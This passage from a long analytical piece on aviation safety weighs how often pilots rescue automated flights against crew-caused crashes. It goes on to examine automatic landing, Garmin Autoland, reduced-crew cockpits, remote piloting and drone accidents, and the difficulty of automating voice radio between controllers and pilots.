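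Much else improved in those years. Engines fail less often, simulators are more realistic, airlines share safety data, and crews train to question one another. Newer aircraft also tend to fly for richer airlines with better maintenance. The lifetime accident rate of the earliest jets mostly reflects the 1960s. In the United States, a government and industry team set out in 1998 to cut the rate of airline deaths by 80 percent through dozens of measures, and by 2007 it reported a fall of 83 percent. Holbrook and colleagues doubt that anyone can credit a change in accident rates to a single measure. At about one fatal accident per 10 million flights, a real improvement can take up to six years to show in the statistics, while thousands of other things change.

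### Accidents that crews cause

The flights that crews save have to be weighed against crashes of airworthy aircraft. PARC/CAST found manual handling errors in more than 60 percent of the 26 accident reports it reviewed, although it had chosen accidents involving flight path control, where such errors are most likely. A competent automatic system that kept controlling the airspeed would probably have prevented crashes like Asiana 214.

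Some pilots have crashed on purpose. In November 2013 the captain of LAM Mozambique Airlines Flight 470, alone in the cockpit, set the autopilot to descend into the ground, killing all 33 people aboard. In March 2015 a Germanwings copilot locked his captain out and did the same over the French Alps, killing 150. Manufacturers' accident statistics generally leave out hostile acts, so these two flights may not be among Holbrook's 388 accidents. Adding them would raise the number of human-caused accidents by less than 1 percent.

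These crashes are still a serious argument for automation, because no amount of training or practice removes this risk, and two in ten years account for a noticeable share of the deaths on an otherwise very safe generation of aircraft. They are also an argument against flying with one pilot, because in both crashes the pilot waited until he was alone.

### The Hudson River landing

On January 15, 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 struck a flock of geese below 3,000 feet, shortly after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York, and lost almost all thrust in both engines. About three and a half minutes later, Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed the A320 on the Hudson River. All 155 people aboard survived.

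The crew used their own judgment in choosing the river, and the NTSB concluded that this gave the people aboard a better chance of survival than trying for an airport. In later simulations, pilots who knew what was coming and turned back immediately reached a runway only about half the time. When investigators added 35 seconds for the crew to grasp what had happened and decide, the attempt failed. A computer that could immediately recognize the loss of both engines might have turned back without delay, but with those odds and a dense city below, turning back would have been riskier than landing on the river.

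The automation helped in the last seconds. Sullenberger had let the speed fall lower than he intended, and the stall protection let him pull the stick fully back near the water without risk of stalling. It also softened his final nose-up command, which was a small drawback. The protection was available partly because he had started the small generator in the tail before the checklist called for it, which kept the flight control computers fully powered.

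The flight is hard to score. Holbrook's definition counts it among the 388 accidents rather than the 244 million successes, because the aircraft never flew again. We also can't divide the credit between the crew and the software, because each depended on the other.

### What range the evidence allows

No single number describes how often crews rescue a flight. The rate depends on the failure:

| Failure | Crews that brought the aircraft through | Main weakness of the evidence |
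|---|---|---|
| False sensor reading with the original MCAS | 1 of 3 | Three flights, and a system that kept undoing the pilots' inputs |
| Loss of airspeed readings on the Airbus A330 and A340 | 28 of 29 | Some uneventful recoveries went unreported |
| Six faults in the NASA and FAA simulator | All | Alert volunteers, and too few flights to detect rare failures |
| Any malfunction on an ordinary flight | More than 99.99 percent | Most of these flights probably needed no rescue |

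The airspeed cases are the best guide to failures that leave the aircraft flyable but need a prompt and correct response. There are only 29 of them, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 82 percent to more than 99 percent. The invented values of 0.90 and 0.99 for unpracticed and practiced crews both fall within that range, so real flights provide too little evidence to show how much practice changes the outcome.

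The number of rescues per flight is even less certain. The well-known cases put it at one in 40 million or more, and Holbrook's figure would put it at one in five if every malfunction had been a near-crash. The break-even point, one in 790,000, lies between them. Given how often today's autopilots hand control to a pilot by design, crews very probably save more flights than they lose in today's airliners.

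This conclusion does not carry over to an aircraft built to fly without a crew, because nobody has yet measured f for one. Holbrook and Null (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Focusing on Human Error*, argue that removing people before anyone understands what they contribute introduces unknown risks. By their numbers, a crewless fleet could lose no more than one aircraft in 629,000 flights if it were to match the average of 2007 to 2016. If one flight in five has a malfunction and nothing else goes wrong, the software would have to handle all but one in 126,000 of those flights. To match the fatal accident rate of the newest generation, it would have to handle all but one in about two million.

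## Aircraft designed to land without a pilot

Engineers can answer the brittleness argument directly. Today's airliners need a pilot to rescue them because their designers let the automation switch itself off, as the A330's autopilot did when it lost its airspeed readings over the Atlantic. If the automation kept working after a fault and could always land on a runway, r would drop out of the accident-rate formula, and pilots' manual skills would no longer matter. Parts of this already exist. Airliners can land themselves in fog, some small aircraft can make an emergency landing by themselves at the push of a button, and drones fly with nobody aboard.

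### How an airliner lands in fog after a fault

In the thickest fog, pilots may not see the runway until the wheels are almost on it. If the autopilot failed at 50 feet, they would have a few seconds to land without being able to see where to steer. British engineers faced this problem with the Trident, which in 1965 became the first airliner to touch down automatically with passengers aboard. British authorities wanted the system to cause no more than one fatal accident in ten million landings.

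Automatic landing systems come in two kinds. A fail-passive system disconnects after a fault without upsetting the flight path, and the pilot must then land by eye or climb away. A fail-operational system can complete the landing after a fault because it has enough channels (separate sets of sensors and computers) to identify the faulty one. Two simple channels are not enough, because if they disagree, the system can't tell which is wrong. Some Boeings use three autopilots, so that two can outvote the third. The Airbus A320 has two autopilots, each with one half that calculates commands and another that checks them. If the halves disagree, that autopilot disconnects and the other takes over.

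The crew engages all the autopilots for the approach. If a channel fails early, the pilots can climb away, or they can continue if the visibility is good enough for a less capable system. If a channel fails below a set height, typically 100 or 200 feet, the landing continues on the remaining channels.

The system only has to survive a second fault for about half a minute, which makes the engineers' task much easier. Suppose each of three channels fails once in 10,000 hours (an invented figure) and the system needs two of them. The table also uses the beta-factor model, with shared causes accounting for 5 percent of each channel's failures.

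| | Last 30 seconds of a landing | Whole 10-hour flight |
|---|---|---|
| A given channel fails | 1 in 1.2 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two of the three fail separately | 1 in 480 billion | 1 in 330,000 |
| A shared cause disables all three | 1 in 24 million | 1 in 20,000 |

With these numbers, the landing meets the old British target, but the same equipment would miss it by a factor of 500 if it had to fly an aircraft for ten hours with no one to help. The record of automatic landing is therefore weaker evidence for crewless flight than it first appears. Shared causes account for nearly all the risk in both columns.

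To reduce shared causes of failure, manufacturers use dissimilar redundancy, meaning backups of a different design. On the A320, a computer called the SEC can move the elevators if the ELACs fail (the ELAC is the computer whose software grounded much of the fleet in 2025). A different supplier built the SEC around a different processor, with separately written software. The Boeing 777's main flight control computers each contain three makes of processor. These differences protect well against a defective chip, but less well against a mistake in the requirements that every team works from. Knight and Leveson's programmers also made matching errors even when they worked separately.

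Automatic landing also leaves much of the job to people and the airport. The crew chooses the runway and sets up the approach, and controllers keep other aircraft from disturbing the radio beams. Wind limits are usually tighter than for a manual landing. In 2020 Airbus landed an A350 automatically using cameras, which would remove the need for the beams.

### Garmin's emergency Autoland

Garmin, a maker of cockpit electronics, went further with a system for small aircraft, many of which carry only one pilot. It introduced Autoland in 2019, and the FAA approved the first aircraft in 2020. More than 1,700 aircraft now have it, according to King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*. An emergency landing goes through these steps:

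1. A pilot or passenger presses a button. The system also starts by itself if the pilot stops touching the controls for a certain time or the cabin loses pressure.
2. The software picks an airport, taking account of such things as runway length, weather and fuel.
3. The autopilot flies there, while a synthetic voice broadcasts the aircraft's position and intentions on the emergency frequency and the airport's own.
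4. Near the runway, the system lowers the flaps and landing gear.
5. After touchdown it brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines.

A pilot who recovers can switch Autoland off. Otherwise the system needs nothing from anyone aboard.

Garmin confirmed that its Autoland system was first used from start to finish in an actual emergency on December 20, 2025. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers was climbing out of Aspen, Colorado, when it lost cabin pressure at about 23,000 feet. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and Autoland engaged automatically. It flew the aircraft to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed it, as AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) describes.

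Neither pilot was incapacitated. The operator said that the pilots chose to leave the system on because they were in cloud and icing over mountains, did not know why the pressure had gone, and could use either all of the emergency system or none of it. They watched it throughout and were ready to take over. The broadcasts still announced "pilot incapacitation". In its first statement, carried in ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025), the FAA said only that the pilot had lost communication with controllers and that the system had been activated. The false message did no harm, since controllers would have cleared the way in either case.

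The tower treated the King Air as an emergency aircraft without a radio, cleared it to land on any runway and gave it the wind in case someone could hear. It told another pilot that the airport was closed and that nobody knew when it would reopen. Because of this help, Autoland did not have to understand an instruction, fit into a line of arrivals, give way to anyone or taxi off the runway, all of which are hard problems for software. Controllers can give this help to one aircraft, but if a shared fault sent fifty into emergency landings in the same half hour, they could not close an airport for each.

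One success is also weak evidence of reliability. By the usual 95 percent standard, it would be consistent with a system that works only one time in twenty. The testing and analysis behind the FAA's approval are better evidence, and Autoland can be far from perfect and still be worth having. Automation usually has a pilot as its backup, but Autoland is the backup for a pilot who can no longer fly. Suppose a lone pilot collapses once in a million flights and Autoland then succeeds nine times in ten. Together they would lose one aircraft in ten million flights. If the same system flew every flight alone with the same success rate, it would lose one in ten.

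### One pilot flying, one asleep

Manufacturers of large aircraft want to begin with a smaller change, extended minimum-crew operations, in which one pilot would fly alone during cruise while the other rested. Single-pilot operations, with one pilot from takeoff to landing, might follow. EASA began studying the idea after Airbus and Dassault approached it in support of a rule change, according to ALPA's *European Regulators Prepare for Reduced Crew Operations* (2024). The manufacturers argue that modern cockpits are automated enough for one pilot to manage cruise, and that new equipment and training can make up for the absence of the second pilot.

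EASA commissioned Dutch and German researchers to test that case. They reviewed earlier studies, surveyed pilots and ran two simulator experiments, one of them in an A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) summarises what an aircraft loses when the second pilot is asleep for up to two and a half hours.

| What the second pilot does now | What the researchers found |
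|---|---|
| Notices that a colleague is ill or drowsy | In an older simulator study, colleagues took 90 seconds on average to spot subtle incapacitation; no single instrument can detect every kind |
| Checks decisions | After a simulated failure, one lone pilot picked the wrong diversion airport and corrected it only when the colleague came back |
| Takes over | Grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes |
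| Puts on an oxygen mask when pressure fails | At 35,000 feet a person stays alert for only 15 to 30 seconds, which a sleeper would also need for waking up |
| Lets the other pilot leave the seat | Healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between toilet visits on average |

EASA's conclusion that nobody can yet show reduced-crew cruise to be equally safe does not mean it is unsafe. The researchers could not judge how well the planned cockpit systems would work because manufacturers had not given them the details, and the experiments had few participants. Crews in the simulator showed no measurable effect of grogginess after an interrupted rest, and they handled an engine fire as well as crews whose rest was not interrupted. But the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began.

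The 35 minutes are the main difficulty for this kind of backup. Air France 447 hit the sea less than five minutes after its autopilot disconnected, and its captain, who had only just gone to rest, was back in the cockpit within two. Reduced-crew cruise still depends on a human to step in when the automation fails, and it makes one of the two pilots slower to do so. Rutten and colleagues therefore made it a precondition that the autopilot still work after a system failure, which excludes the failure that started the Air France accident.

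Pilot fatigue is an argument both for and against reduced-crew cruise. In October 2026 the European Cockpit Association, a pilots' union body, published a survey of some 7,200 pilots. *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots* (Walsh, 2026) reported that nearly 77 percent had experienced microsleeps in the cockpit in the previous four weeks, though tired pilots may have been more likely to respond. A planned rest could reduce such lapses, and some pilots in the NASA and FAA simulator study liked reduced-crew cruise for that reason, but a pilot alone in the cockpit has no colleague there to notice if they fall asleep.

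Smaller crews would also give each long-haul pilot more practice. With two pilots sharing eight 10-hour flights a month, each would make four landings, twice as many as in a crew of four. This would help their hand skills, but they would also spend hours alone supervising an autopilot, which is when the 747 pilots' minds wandered most.

The financial case is less settled than either side suggests. Rutten and colleagues expected no economic benefit, assuming that the limits on pilots' working hours would stay as they are. Airlines would save money by carrying fewer pilots on long flights only if regulators let two pilots work longer days.

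Goytia's *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (2025) reports that EASA has postponed its decision on reduced-crew operations from 2027. In the meantime, EASA wants manufacturers to prove new "smart cockpit" equipment on flights with two pilots. The unions regard the delay as a pause. In AirlineGeeks' *ALPA Says Single-Pilot Efforts Not Finished* (2025), an ALPA representative called the idea "paused and not over", and in December 2026 the ITF brought cabin crew, controllers and engineers into the campaign against it. ALPA's president, Jason Ambrosi, argued there that two pilots check each other's work, share the load and can replace each other. The research findings support him on all three points for today's cockpits, but they cannot rule out that a future cockpit could do as well.

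### Pilots on the ground

Pilots in the NASA and FAA study also discussed a "virtual co-pilot", a trained person on the ground who could help a lone pilot with checklists and radio calls. Werfelman reports that some thought this would make flying alone more acceptable. With uncrewed aircraft, all the pilots are on the ground, and these aircraft have been flying long enough to have an accident record.

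A remote pilot depends on a radio or satellite link, so the aircraft needs a plan for when the link fails. In a typical lost-link procedure, the aircraft transmits a code alerting controllers to the failure and flies to a preset point where the signal may return. If it doesn't, the aircraft follows a preset route to a landing site, or to a place where a crash would hurt nobody. Controllers know the route in advance and keep other traffic away, so the aircraft can follow a simple plan, as with Autoland.

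The plan is software and can fail. In August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout, a helicopter drone, lost its control link in Maryland and failed to return to base as programmed. It flew about 23 miles and entered restricted airspace near Washington before its operators regained control.

The remote pilot can also be the weak point. In April 2006 a Predator B drone on border patrol crashed near Nogales, Arizona, after its pilot's console froze. By the NTSB's account, he switched control to the neighboring console without working through the checklist. A lever there that had controlled the camera now controlled the engine's fuel, and it was in the cutoff position. The engine stopped, and the aircraft glided into the ground without injuring anyone. The pilot had 27 hours on that type. As the manual backup, he had to do an unfamiliar task quickly without seeing or feeling the aircraft, and he failed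 at the second stage of a takeover, which is understanding what the controls are now doing.

Military drones crashed often in those years. In 2014, The Washington Post counted more than 400 large US military drones that had crashed since 2001. In the five years to 2013, the Predator had nearly 5 serious accidents per 100,000 flight hours, more than twice the rate of the F-16 fighter. These figures are old, and the early Predator was a cheap aircraft with one engine and few duplicate systems that often flew in war zones, so its record is weak evidence of what an airliner's builders could achieve. Pilots also did not cause most of the accidents in every type of drone. A 2004 FAA review by Kevin Williams found that human factors played a part in 21 to 68 percent of accidents, depending on the model.

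The Air Force's Predator operations show how one group of pilots can lose a skill altogether. Satellite links add a delay of a second or more, too long for landing by hand, so a crew near the runway took off and landed while a crew thousands of miles away flew the mission and got no landing practice. Automatic landing, which the Army chose for its similar Gray Eagle, removes the need to land by hand but leaves nobody in practice.

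Airlines would save the most if one remote pilot watched many aircraft. If each of ten aircraft needed manual help once in 10,000 flight hours, a remote pilot watching all ten for 1,000 hours a year would take over about once a year, compared with once in ten years for a pilot aboard a single aircraft. That is still very little practice. If one problem affected all ten aircraft at once, nine would have to wait for help.

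### Faults nobody listed, and data that everyone shares

The King Air landing is some evidence that automation need not foresee every cause of trouble. Nobody aboard knew why the cabin had lost pressure, but Autoland could still respond correctly because descending and landing was right for almost any cause. This method fails when damage has changed the aircraft itself. After an engine burst on Qantas Flight 32 in 2010, the crew spent most of an hour working out which systems still worked, then tested how the damaged aircraft handled before trying to land. An automatic system that relied on the normal approach speed and stopping distance could have run the aircraft off the runway.

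False data that all the channels share is harder to deal with, because voting assumes that most of them are right. Most were wrong in November 2008, when water froze inside two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on an Airbus A320 during a test flight near Perpignan, France. Both stuck at nearly the same reading, so the computers rejected the third sensor, the only one working. The stall protection did not act when the crew slowed the aircraft to test it, and all seven people aboard died. The accident is not evidence in favor of pilots, because the human crew trusted the protection and flew the aircraft into the stall.

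GPS spoofing, the transmission of false satellite signals, is a current example of this problem. Every receiver aboard may report the same plausible but wrong position. Rutten and colleagues class such faults, which produce wrong data without an alert, as the hardest for a pilot to detect. Engineers can add position sources that a spoofer cannot falsify at the same time, such as motion sensors, cameras and ground beacons, but the software then needs a rule for choosing which to use when they conflict.

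Regulators are preparing for aircraft that depend on such rules. EASA's latest concept paper on AI, from June 2026, covers advanced automation whose human user may be remote or absent, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. The agency has not yet turned this general framework into rules for individual fields of aviation.

### Proving one accident in ten million

A newly designed crewless airliner would have to match the newest crewed ones, which have about one fatal accident in ten million flights. If p is the true accident rate, the chance of flying n flights without an accident is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a clean record to rule out p at 95 percent confidence, that chance must be no more than 5 percent:

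(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3/p

If p is one in ten million, n is 30 million flights, the figure behind Butler and Finelli's pessimism. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each making five flights a day, would need more than 16 years to complete them, with no accidents and no significant change to the software. One accident would raise the requirement to about 47 million flights. Showing that the aircraft match Holbrook's accident rate for 2007 to 2016, one in 629,000 flights, would take only 1.9 million flights, or about a year for the same fleet, but that rate includes accidents in which nobody died.

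Engineers instead test individual parts that fail often enough to measure, then calculate how rarely those parts fail together. For example, 30,000 flights without a failure can support a failure rate of one in 10,000 flights for a single channel. If two channels each have that rate and fail independently, both would fail on the same flight only once in 100 million flights.

Proving that the two channels fail independently is just as hard. For both to fail together on no more than one flight in ten million, no more than one in 1,000 of a channel's failures can come from a cause that also disables the other. Proving that by counting would take about 3,000 failures of the first channel, with the second still working each time. At one failure per 10,000 flights, that is 30 million flights again. Certifiers therefore have to accept an engineering argument, based on different hardware, software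 and sensors, that shared causes are rare enough. The L104 software passed certification before airlines installed it across much of the A320 fleet.

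## Voice radio between pilots and controllers

Even a crewless aircraft with a proven safety record would normally have to communicate with pilots and controllers who give and take instructions by voice. Garmin's Autoland avoided this problem near Denver only because the tower closed the airport for it.

### One instruction and its readback

Controllers and pilots mostly talk over very high frequency (VHF) radio. Only one person can speak at a time on each frequency, and everyone tuned in can hear. A controller opens with the aircraft's call sign, usually the airline's name and a number, so other crews know the message is not for them. The instruction follows in standard phrases, each with one agreed meaning. "Hold short" of a runway, for example, means stop before reaching it. Speakers say most numbers digit by digit, because "thirteen" and "thirty" sound alike through static.

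The pilot then gives a readback, repeating the instruction and the call sign. US controllers must "ensure that items read back are correct", according to the rule quoted in *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition* (Chen, Kopald et al., 2017).

*Towards Proactive Air Traffic Safety with Speech LLMs* (Chung, 2026) gives an example from a real recording. A controller tells easyJet flight 6941 to descend to flight level 110, about 11,000 feet. The pilot reads back the right call sign but the wrong level, "one three zero". If the controller notices and repeats the correct level, the error is fixed within seconds. If the controller hears what they expect to hear, the aircraft levels off 2,000 feet higher than planned, perhaps at an altitude another flight is using.

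### How often readbacks go wrong

*Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues, 2017) covers ten hours of radio traffic that the Kansas City high-altitude center handled in June 2016. Controllers gave 1,169 instructions, and pilots read back nine of them wrongly. The error rate had hardly changed since a similar study in 1993.

| Airspace and date | Instructions read back wrongly | Wrong readbacks that controllers did not correct |
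|---|---|---|
| US high-altitude centers, 1993 | 0.76% | 11% |
| US towers, 1993 and 1996 | 1% or less | 40% |
| Kansas City center, 2016 | 0.77% | 22% (2 of 9) |
| US approach control, a study published by 2017 | 6% | 92% |

The alarming numbers in the last row probably reflect a different way of counting errors. Chen and colleagues examined 150 exchanges between ground controllers and pilots at Kennedy Airport in New York and found many readbacks that differed from the instruction without being wrong. Pilots changed the order of a taxi route, or left out a turn that was the only sensible way to go, and the controllers did not correct them. A researcher who counted every such difference as an error would find many errors and almost no corrections.

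The Kansas City sample contained only nine errors, so the true share of errors that controllers miss there could be anywhere from about 3 to 60 percent. The overall error rate is better established because several studies agree on it.

*Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026) sorts errors by consequence and ranks a missing altitude, heading or runway as more serious than a missing speed or radio frequency. Eight of the nine Kansas City errors were wrong frequencies. A pilot who dials a wrong frequency loses contact for a while. In an earlier study of such reports, commercial flights were out of contact for 16 minutes on average. That is a nuisance in cruise and could be much worse near an airport.

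The main danger at towers is a runway incursion, in which an aircraft enters a runway without permission. Chen and colleagues attributed 129 incursions over six years to readback errors, or about one for every 163,000 errors that controllers failed to correct. Their estimate assumes that some 500 US towers are busy day and night. Many close at night, so the risk per error is higher, though still very small.

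Pilots and controllers talked over each other far more often than they misheard each other. In the Kansas City recordings, about 1.9 percent of transmissions overlapped with another, or roughly 70 in ten hours, compared with nine readback errors. The channel was in use 35 percent of the time on average and 64 percent in the busiest hour. The busiest hours came with heavy traffic, storms and turbulence, when pilots most need to ask for a different route or altitude.

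### Tenerife, 1977

On March 27, 1977, two Boeing 747s were on the same runway in fog at Los Rodeos airport on Tenerife, in the Canary Islands. A KLM aircraft stood at one end, ready to depart, while a Pan Am aircraft was still taxiing toward it. The controllers had no ground radar and could see neither aircraft.

The controller gave the KLM crew the route to fly after takeoff, which was not permission to take off. The first officer read the route back and added that they were "now at takeoff". The captain had already begun to accelerate. The controller, who seems to have thought the aircraft was waiting in position, said "OK" and then told the crew to stand by. The Pan Am crew reported at the same moment that they were still on the runway, and the overlapping transmissions reached the KLM cockpit mostly as a squeal. Either message, heard clearly, could have stopped the takeoff. The collision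 killed 583 people, the most in any aviation accident.

The readback revealed the misunderstanding, but its wording was ambiguous. In response, the industry changed its standard wording. Controllers and pilots now say "takeoff" only when giving, accepting or canceling permission to take off, and say "departure" otherwise. This change does not address overlapping transmissions.

The shared channel also gave the KLM crew another chance to realize that the runway might not be clear. A few seconds later they could hear the Pan Am crew agree to report when clear of the runway, and the flight engineer asked whether the other aircraft was still on it. The captain dismissed the question.

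### Washington, 2025

On the night of January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet landing at Reagan National Airport collided over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), found that radio communication with the helicopter crew had failed twice.

About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the crew that a jet south of them was circling to runway 33, but static covered the word "circling". The investigators thought this word might have alerted the crew that the jet would turn across their path, since only 5 to 7 percent of arrivals from the south used that runway. The instructor pilot said he had the jet in sight, but he had probably picked out the wrong lights.

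About 17 seconds before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew to pass behind the jet. While the controller was speaking, one of the pilots pressed the transmit switch for 0.8 seconds, and a crew cannot receive while it transmits. The investigator Bramble (2026) reports in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that the crew heard only "PAT", the start of their call sign, and "CRJ", the type of jet. The instructor pilot replied that he had an aircraft in sight and asked to keep clear of it visually, and the controller approved.

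That reply did not repeat "pass behind", a sign that the instruction had not gotten through. The controller was poorly placed to notice because he was working the airplane and helicopter positions together, with 12 aircraft on his frequencies, and had exchanged 29 transmissions with them in two minutes. Nothing in the tower showed him that someone had talked over him. A readback protects against errors only if the controller has enough attention to check it.

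The crews also could not hear each other, because the controller spoke on both frequencies but the helicopters and airplanes replied on separate ones. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, reprints the investigators' conclusion that this reduced pilots' awareness of the traffic. On a shared frequency, the helicopter crew would have heard the jet's pilots accept the circling approach to runway 33. But that frequency would also have been more crowded, with more overlapping calls.

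The NTSB found that the probable cause lay mainly with the FAA, which had placed a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path and relied too heavily on pilots to see and avoid one another. Radio problems were therefore not the main cause. Automation might well have prevented the collision. In the NTSB's simulations, a newer collision-avoidance system, modified to give instructions at lower altitudes, cut the risk by more than 90 percent without relying on voice radio.

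Engineers have known for decades how to reduce blocked calls. After a petition in 1984, the FAA issued two equipment standards. Manufacturers widely adopted the one that stops a stuck microphone from jamming a channel. Only one company received approval under the other, which deals with simultaneous calls. The FAA proposed to cancel that standard in 2012 but dropped the plan in July 2025, citing the Washington collision. The NTSB has since asked for a way to alert controllers and crews to blocked calls.

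### Why aviation still relies on voice

A voice channel needs only a radio and a person at each end. A 1960s trainer and a new airliner can use the same frequency regardless of what computers they carry, so voice radio works without first upgrading the whole fleet.

Voice also lets pilots and controllers make requests that nobody planned for. About a tenth of the controllers' transmissions in the Kansas City recordings answered pilots' requests or questions, and a quarter of the pilots' requests concerned weather or turbulence. A pilot can ask whether anyone ahead has found smoother air, and a crew that has just reported can answer. On Flight 1549, Sullenberger told the controller in plain English that he was going into the Hudson, which a menu of standard messages might not have let him say.

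Because everyone on the frequency listens, pilots can catch errors that concern other people. If a crew about to cross a runway hears the controller clear someone else to land on it, they can stop and ask. But every crew must also listen to dozens of messages meant for others.

### What a machine would have to do

Software on the voice channel has to turn noisy, accented and often very fast speech into text, then work out which aircraft the message is for and what that aircraft must do. It also has to answer promptly in standard phrases and request clarification when the meaning is uncertain.

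Speed is the easiest part. Chung's system takes about 0.8 seconds per step, or 2.4 seconds for three steps in a row. In the Kansas City recordings, about eight seconds passed on average between the start of a controller's instruction to change frequency and the start of the pilot's reply.

The Kansas City pilots asked controllers to repeat something 28 times, three times as often as they read something back wrongly. Much of the low error rate depends on people noticing that they missed a word and asking again. A system that always gave its best guess would make errors in many of those cases.

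### Word errors and errors of meaning

Researchers usually measure speech recognition by word error rate, which is the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. In 2026, the rates on real aviation radio were mostly between 15 and 25 percent.

| Work | Speech used in the test | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chung | Simulated controller speech, recorded cleanly | 1.2% |
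| Chung | Real radio, Czech-accented | 16.7% |
| *ATCCaps* (2026) | Its own test recordings | 14.9% |
| *ATCCaps* | Real radio, Czech-accented | 20.0% |
| Park and Yang (2026) | Daytona Beach tower, after training on local recordings and synthetic speech | 21.9% |

Chung's two rows come from models of the same type, but the model tested on real radio made about 14 times as many errors as the one tested on clean speech. Accuracy on clean speech is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on a working frequency.

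Training speech recognition software on local speech greatly reduces its errors. Park and Yang report in *An Eight-Layer Framework for Synthetic ATC Speech Generation* that a widely used general model got 66.8 percent of words wrong at Daytona Beach, but 26.1 percent after training on 673 transmissions from the same tower, about 41 minutes of speech. Chung cites similar work on Southeast Asian accents that brought the rate down to 9.8 percent. But an aircraft that diverts in an emergency may land at an airport whose accents and place names were not in its software's training data, just when understanding the tower matters most.

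Counting word errors does not show whether a machine would act correctly. Software that drops "one" from "turn left heading one five zero" has missed only one word in six, but the instruction is useless, whereas mishearing "good day" does no harm. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (2026) makes the same distinction for ground movements, where a wrong call sign can give one aircraft's clearance to another and a missed clearance limit can send an aircraft onto a runway.

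Park and Yang therefore also measured how much of the operational content was transcribed correctly. Adding 288 synthetic transmissions to the training data lowered the word error rate from 26.1 to 21.9 percent, but the number of call signs transcribed in full fell from 79 to 76 out of 133. Headings also got slightly worse, while runways improved. The overall change in operational content was too small to distinguish from chance. When they repeated the training five times with different random starting points, the average gain in word accuracy shrank to less than one percentage point, and the synthetic speech made results worse in two of the five runs. A lower word error rate is therefore weak evidence that a system has become safer to rely on.

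Chung separately tested how well the model extracts meaning, using written transcripts so that mishearing played no part. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.96 for call signs but only 0.67 for commands and for values such as altitudes. It got everything right in 21 of 56 samples. Chung blames much of this on inconsistent labels, for instance when the answer key includes "at" before a wind speed and the model leaves it out. Some of his examples support this, but 56 samples are too few to show how many of the errors were harmless.

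By a rough calculation, the software could mishear only about one important word in 1,300 if it is to match pilots, who read back about 0.8 percent of instructions wrongly. This assumes that an instruction contains ten important words, counting the call sign and the digits, and that the software mishears each one independently of the others. If it misheard each with a probability of 1 percent, it would get at least one important word wrong in about 10 percent of instructions.

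This comparison is somewhat unfair to the software. Errors cluster in bad transmissions, so fewer instructions would be damaged than the calculation implies. Software can also use knowledge that a transcript lacks. It could discard any call sign that does not match an aircraft in the sector, just as a pilot ignores an instruction that makes no sense. Its readback would also let the controller catch most of its errors. But if software on every aircraft on the frequency misheard 5 instructions in 100, the controller would have to correct one error every ten minutes at the Kansas City pace, compared with about one an hour now.

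### Machines that listen, and machines that speak

Software could monitor the radio channel before it takes part in it. Chen and colleagues at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the FAA, designed a system that compares each instruction with its readback and alerts the controller only if the controller has not corrected a mismatch within a set time. They asked ten retired controllers what the display should show. The controllers wanted to see the difference between the two messages but did not want the system to suggest a correction, because that took too much of the decision away from them.

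Chung's system caught the easyJet pilot's "one three zero" in this way. Results from other studies are mixed. In a 2024 comparison that Chung cites, people judged readbacks correctly 95.6 percent of the time and an automated system did so 59.9 percent of the time. Chung also cites a 2022 study whose system detected more than 80 percent of errors.

False alarms could limit the value of such a monitor even if it improved. At the Kansas City rates, pilots would read back 77 of every 10,000 instructions wrongly, and controllers would miss 17 of those errors. Suppose a monitor detects 80 percent of errors and wrongly flags 5 percent of correct readbacks, both invented figures. It would catch about 14 of the errors that controllers missed and raise nearly 500 false alarms. Tower controllers already get many false alarms. Homendy cites estimates that 81 to 87 percent of conflict alerts are nuisances,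 and at Washington the alert sounded in the background of 18 of the controller's transmissions in the half hour before the collision. He responded to the last alert in about six seconds, but people learn to ignore an alert that is usually wrong.

Trials so far have mostly covered half of the conversation, or kept it off a live frequency:

- The FAA demonstrated a safety monitor at Kennedy Airport that listened for a limited set of phrases, and only from controllers, whose speech is clearer than pilots'.
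- Autoland speaks on live frequencies during an emergency but does not understand replies.
- *ASTRA* (2026) describes a training simulator in which software plays the pilots, so that a trainee controller can talk to simulated traffic.
- *Language Conditioning Improves Accuracy of Aircraft Goal Prediction in Non-Towered Airspace* (2025) used 250 recorded calls from an airfield without a tower, where pilots announce their own movements. Its software made many word errors but usually identified the speaker and the pilot's intention.

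The last result is encouraging for crewless aircraft because it shows that software can sometimes recover the meaning from a poor transcript. But working out that a pilot intends to land is easier than working out the exact altitude in an instruction, which an aircraft must obey.

The simulator may be the most useful of the four in the near term. Software that plays the pilots could make it cheaper for controllers to rehearse equipment failures, and a misheard word in a simulator puts no aircraft at risk.

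Synthetic speech also brings a new risk, because software that can imitate a controller well enough to train people could help someone impersonate one. VHF voice radio does not verify who is speaking, and pilots rely on the voice sounding right and the instruction making sense.

### Does voice hold automation back or keep people in practice?

Supporters of automation can fairly call voice a bottleneck. Software may resolve several conflicts in an instant, but a controller has to speak the instructions one at a time, wait for each readback, and hope that nobody else transmits at the same time. In the Kansas City recordings, 61 percent of the controllers' transmissions only handed aircraft from one sector to the next. Even if a crewless airliner could do everything else, it would also need to solve the speech recognition problem before it could fly among ordinary traffic. Replacing the listeners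 with machines would not remove the bottleneck, since two computers exchanging instructions in spoken English would still have to take turns.

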